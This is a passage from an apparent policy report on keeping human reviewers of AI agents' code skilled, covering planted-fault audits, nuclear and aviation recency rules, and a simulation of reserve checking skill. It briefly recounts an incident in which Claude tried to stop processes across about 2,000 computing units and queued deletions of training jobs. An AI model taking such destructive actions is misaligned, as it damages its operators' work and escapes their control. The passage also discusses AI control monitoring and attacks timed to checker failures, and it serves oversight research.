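Practice without AI is harder to organise than it sounds. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. About a quarter did so in the second pilot, even after explicit warnings. A company that schedules such practice may have to switch the tools off. It also has to accept slower work on those days, which would be very noticeable if developers had a target for completed pull requests.

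Role separation has the best evidence behind it but fits software development badly. A developer who runs an agent wants its work to pass, and a colleague who reviews it usually has their own target to meet. At He and colleagues' company, time spent on someone else's code did not add to a reviewer's own count of pull requests. Full separation would require reviewers whom the company doesn't judge by output. A cheaper version would reserve such reviewers for changes that could do serious damage, and count reviewing as work in its own right.

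Review times are easy to collect, but a fast approval, like an unedited message draft, doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could misuse the data for performance appraisals. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a page open without reading it. Planted errors could test whether review times reflect care. If reviewers miss more planted errors as they speed up, the company would have grounds to treat speed as a warning, and if they don't, it could stop timing them.

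### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider whether people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They respond that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence suggests that people do adapt, though not always by reviewing better. Claude Code users wrote rules to avoid approval prompts, and the company in the study by He and colleagues sent more of its code to automated reviewers.

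Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better tools will suffice. They agree that tools help, but argue that explanations are useful only to people who still have the skill and energy to question them, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or a bad incentive. This is a good argument against relying on giving reviewers more to read, but a weaker one against tools that take over the decision. Auto mode did much better than people at blocking dangerous commands, so the case for having a person answer every prompt looks weak for that narrow task. It is harder to judge whether a large change does what the company needs, and no comparable test has measured people against software on that task.

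The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to review them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances no one has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers could make alignment worse. Anthropic describes one of its own long-running sessions in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The incident suggests that agents still need review, but it supports automated review more than human review, because auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

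### Who checks these reviewers

In most companies, the main check, if any, on a developer who approves an agent's work is another developer. Half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* required additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 21 percent relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For contributors classed as fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate was below 30 percent. These contributors' rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference is due to the contributors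 themselves rather than the agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Projects also approved these pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members. The opposite was true of pull requests written without AI.

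A second review doesn't show how accurate the first reviewer is unless someone knows the right answer. Anthropic's published figure of 13.6 percent does measure accuracy, but only for paid testers making one kind of decision in a single study. No company appears to publish a regular measure of how many faults its own engineers catch when they review agents' code. A company could produce one fairly easily by planting faults in pull requests and removing them before release, since code repositories already record who approved each change and when.

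Companies may prefer not to know how many planted faults their reviewers catch, or at least not to publish the figure. A low score would worry customers and could help plaintiffs after an accident. An outside evaluator could measure it, but would need a great deal of access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. A catch rate for planted faults would help competitors much less, so a company would find it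 harder to justify withholding one for that reason.

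## A proposed minimum of unaided checking skill

A company that counted how many planted faults its engineers caught would still have to decide how many are enough. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long set minimums for the people they license, mostly as a number of shifts worked or landings made. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose basing the minimum on errors caught instead. They want organisations to keep a measured reserve of people who can find specified errors when the usual automated checker is unavailable.

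### Shifts and landings

eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, a set of federal rules, requires a licensed operator at a US power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter (56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a tour of the whole plant, before working alone again. Operators also take written exams. Every year, they take an operating test and practise handling events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, using a simulator when the plant itself isn't suitable.

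The airline rule is simpler. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane within the previous 90 days. A pilot who has not must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Both sets can be done in a good simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international routes routinely requalify this way, and many domestic pilots did so during the pandemic.

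Counting shifts or landings measures practice, not skill. A reactor operator could spend a whole quarter of quiet shifts without handling anything unusual, which is why the annual test matters. The pilot rule sets no minimum for how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand.

The reactor rules may soon change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is revising them, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the commission proposed an overhaul that would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". Neither document mentions the minimum number of shifts.

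### An audit of manual flying

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines in January 2013 to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Three years later, it could not tell whether they had, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016). Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide data existed to confirm this. Of nine randomly chosen airlines, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these limited it to "low-threat" environments, in which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

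Asking the pilots would not have filled the gap. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores for flying on basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre, on a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. Official tests could also miss the problem, because they allowed some automation. One pilot who conducted them for the FAA said most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid graded mistakes.

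The auditors were just as concerned about how well pilots monitor the autopilot, the part of the job most like reviewing AI outputs. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they read specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it, beyond listening for pilots' routine call-outs to each other. The auditors recommended measures of monitoring skill that airlines could use in training and evaluation. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as a basis for training. On manual flying, it pointed to a new rule requiring more training. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

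Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did. Another study they cite found that pilots who relied on automation retained their aircraft-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The second finding is more worrying for AI reviewers, whose work is almost entirely thinking. Neither study shows how much practice is enough.

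### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

In Gan and Gan's main example, staff review changes to an important software service with help from an automated analysis tool. The tool works well, so the staff diagnose fewer problems themselves and the organisation sees less reason to pay for practice. Then the tool breaks down, or the software changes so much that the tool no longer covers it. Under the organisation's policy, experienced staff must then check the changes themselves, but nobody has established whether they still can.

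In the main version of the model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. It still saves money by letting some skill decline, because people practising by hand produce less than an AI would, and a good checker leaves few errors for extra skill to catch.

To put numbers on this, Gan and Gan use d', the measure of how well a reviewer tells bad outputs from good ones. They assume that independent sources of evidence add up when squared:

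d'² = baseline evidence + reviewers' skill + checker's evidence

A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 and a checker with a d' of 2 would together reach 2.5, since √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. The simulation sets the baseline, which is what people could detect without special training, at 0.25.

Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of good outputs, and training raises their skill from 1 to 2 on this squared scale. If the checker broke down, they would catch about 14 more errors in every 100 than before the training. On an ordinary day, they would catch 9 more with the weakest checker in the simulation and only about 0.2 more with the strongest.

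The simulated organisations differ only in the quality of their checker. Each checker is out of action for a fifth of the time in the long run, in spells averaging about eight periods. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' skill | Errors caught, checker working | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
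|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would catch 12.6 percent of errors, so the reviewers with the strongest checker have lost most of their advantage over untrained people. They recover fairly quickly because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once.

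Average uptime is a poor guide to this danger because, in the model, two checkers can be down equally often, one in scattered single periods and the other in long spells. When failures tend to last, an organisation whose checker has just failed has more reason to start training, because the skill will probably still be useful by the time people have learned it.

### Why not accept the gap

Over good and bad periods combined, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses only 8.8 percent of errors, against 15.0 percent with the weakest, and has lower costs. An organisation that cares only about the average is therefore right to let its reviewers' skill decline, and a minimum skill level needs some other justification.

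Gan and Gan offer several reasons for setting a minimum level of unaided checking skill. Breakdowns may be too rare for an organisation to estimate how often they will happen, and a minimum doesn't depend on that estimate. Errors may also become more common just when the checker fails, for example because one software change both disables the checker and introduces faults.

An adversary could also wait to attack until the strongest checker had just failed. Reviewers would then miss 78.5 percent of errors, so the average of 8.8 percent would understate the risk. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards against AI systems that might deliberately cause harm, often have a weaker but trusted model choose suspicious outputs for people to audit. Gan and Gan point out that such schemes assume the human auditors recognise every attack they are shown.

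In the simulation, it is fairly cheap to require every organisation to be able to catch half of all errors without its checker. Organisations with the two weaker checkers pay nothing extra, because they already keep enough skill. For the organisation with the strongest checker, the requirement adds about 15 percent to the total cost of upkeep and missed errors, but that total is still less than half that of the organisation with the weakest checker. These results depend on invented prices for practice, training and errors, and a real organisation would have to work out its own.

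### How much skill to hold

To set a minimum, an organisation chooses what share of errors its reviewers must catch and how many needless objections it will tolerate. Suppose it wants them to catch 90 percent of errors while flagging no more than 5 percent of good outputs. The z-values are 1.282 and 1.645, so reviewers need

d' = 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93

That standard is demanding. The capable reviewer in the opening section's example, with a d' of 2.12, would catch only about 68 percent of errors at this false-alarm rate. If the organisation accepted needless objections to 20 percent of good outputs during a breakdown, the same reviewer would catch almost exactly 90 percent. Accepting more false alarms temporarily can therefore replace a lot of training, if someone has time to deal with them.

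Reviewers who only just meet the target when the checker fails may soon fall below it. Suppose that they lose 10 percent of their skill each period and that new training has no effect until four periods after the breakdown begins. The existing skill has to last for the current decision and the next three, by which time 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, of it remains. The starting reserve must therefore be

1 / 0.9³ = 1.37

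times the minimum.

For the 90 percent target, the required skill is 2.93² minus the baseline of 0.25, or about 8.3. Multiplying by 1.37 gives about 11.4, enough to catch 96 percent of errors on the first day. Reviewers who started at exactly 90 percent would catch only about 81 percent by the fourth decision. The organisation can hold less skill if trainees qualify in the meantime, if checking by hand during the breakdown keeps people in practice, or if the checker returns sooner.

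Gan and Gan suggest copying the structure of the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the AI and take regular unaided tests, and anyone who fell below the minimum would return to work under supervision. The required amount of practice would be whatever reviewers need to keep catching enough errors, rather than a fixed number of hours. A regulator could use the same method to set a pass mark for the EU's requirement of "necessary competence".

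### How many test cases it takes

In the test, reviewers judge new cases with known answers without using the checker. The cases must include good outputs as well as bad ones, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

With 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones, the standard error of d' is about 0.25 for reviewers like those with the intermediate checker. If such a reviewer catches 50 percent of the errors and flags 5 percent of the good outputs, the true catch rate at that false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 31 to 69 percent. Using 400 good outputs instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few false alarms.

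A test of this size can distinguish a reviewer who catches half of all errors from one who catches 90 percent, but it can't detect gradual decline in one person. In the simulation, reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill per period without practice or training. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one period's loss, an organisation would need about 7,000 bad outputs and 7,000 good ones in each of two tests. If everyone declined at the same rate, it could do this with about 70 reviewers, each judging 200 cases per test. After five periods without practice, four or five reviewers would be enough to detect the accumulated loss.

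Collecting the cases could also take a long time. At one planted error a week, the rate suggested earlier for mammograms, a reviewer would need nearly two years to see 100. A dedicated test session would be much quicker, but less like ordinary work.

The same cases can help reveal automation bias. In the simulation, reviewers who use the intermediate checker have a d'² of 2.71 without it and 8.96 with it, so the checker adds 6.25, which is its own d'². If real reviewers caught only 80 percent of errors with the checker on, their d'² would be about 6.2, and the checker would be adding only 3.5 of a possible 6.25. They might be deferring to it when it is wrong, or it might mostly catch errors they would have caught anyway. Part of the shortfall could also arise if the checker reports only pass or fail, which gives reviewers less information than a graded score.

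Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker regularly on cases from current work as well. A falling score would be a sign that the checker has stopped working properly, even though it is still producing results.

### Where the proposal is weak

All the striking figures come from a simulation whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Real rates of skill loss are largely unknown, and a period in the model could be a week or a year. The required reserve depends heavily on the rate. Reviewers would need a starting reserve of 1.06 times the minimum if they lost 2 percent of their skill per period instead of 10, and 2.9 times if they lost 30 percent. Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but not the Norwegian and Japanese ones, which found no clear decline.

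A better checker also doesn't always make skill less valuable. If reviewers may flag only under about 2.3 percent of good outputs and detection is still low, a somewhat better checker can make extra skill more valuable. Some tools also give experts more to work with. A detailed scan, for example, may help a radiologist more than a novice. And if people and software overlook the same errors, as the testers and the automated check did in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, their evidence can't simply be added together.

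Planted errors test only for faults that someone has thought of. A checker is especially likely to fail when the work changes, which is also when reviewers will meet unfamiliar errors. The 2016 audit cites a NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The study found that the responses pilots had practised might not carry over well to real flights. Reviewers who pass the same kind of test every year could likewise perform poorly in a real breakdown.

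The measure also leaves out speed. A reviewer may catch 90 percent of errors when given an hour per item, but have only ten minutes per item once the automated checker fails. Engineers at the software company that doubled its output could have enough skill to replace an automated reviewer but far too little time. Gan and Gan say that an organisation should measure how long decisions take, but their formula doesn't include that time.

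For many organisations, waiting out a breakdown may be cheaper than keeping people who can check the work unaided. A company can usually postpone a software update for a day, and a clinic can hold back non-urgent AI drafts, whereas pilots can't stop in mid-air until the autopilot recovers, and a reactor needs competent operators even while it shuts down. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or even zero if the organisation can safely pause the service, call in outside experts in time or use a second checker. The second checker has to fail independently of the first, which is doubtful if both rely on the same model or the same faulty reference material. Pausing becomes harder as a breakdown drags on, and people who planned only to wait may then have to check the work themselves.

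Nor does a minimum level of skill prevent capture. The Gujarat auditors who filed false reports would probably have passed any test of skill.

Incentives could also weaken the test, because the organisations that most need a minimum have the least reason to take it seriously. In the simulation with the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. Such an organisation could plant obvious errors and report excellent results. US reactor companies normally run their operators' exams themselves, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve the programme, can ask for copies of the exams and can give them itself. A minimum for AI reviewers would need similar oversight.

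### A study of teams that adopt the checker at different times

Gan and Gan propose a study that would measure how much skill reviewers lose. Every team in an organisation would eventually receive the same checking tool, but in random order. Researchers would test all the reviewers without the tool, once before the rollout and then at intervals, and record how much practice and training each person got. Comparing teams that already had the tool with teams still waiting for it would separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, which the Polish study could not do.

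If unaided detection fell only in the teams with the tool, the tool would be the likely cause, and repeated tests would show how fast it fell. Researchers could assign extra training at random to learn whether it prevents the decline and what it costs. If reviewers kept their skill despite practising less, the case for a reserve in that kind of work would be much weaker. If a few hours of training a month were enough to prevent the decline, there would be little reason not to require them.

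The comparison would last only as long as some teams were still waiting. A company that gave everyone the tool within six months could learn how skills decline over those months but not in the fifth year, and few companies will want to withhold a useful tool for five years. A large public buyer such as the US Veterans Health Administration may be better placed. It plans to provide colonoscopy software at all its facilities and could randomise the order in which the remaining ones receive it, as long as it also recorded which examinations used the software.
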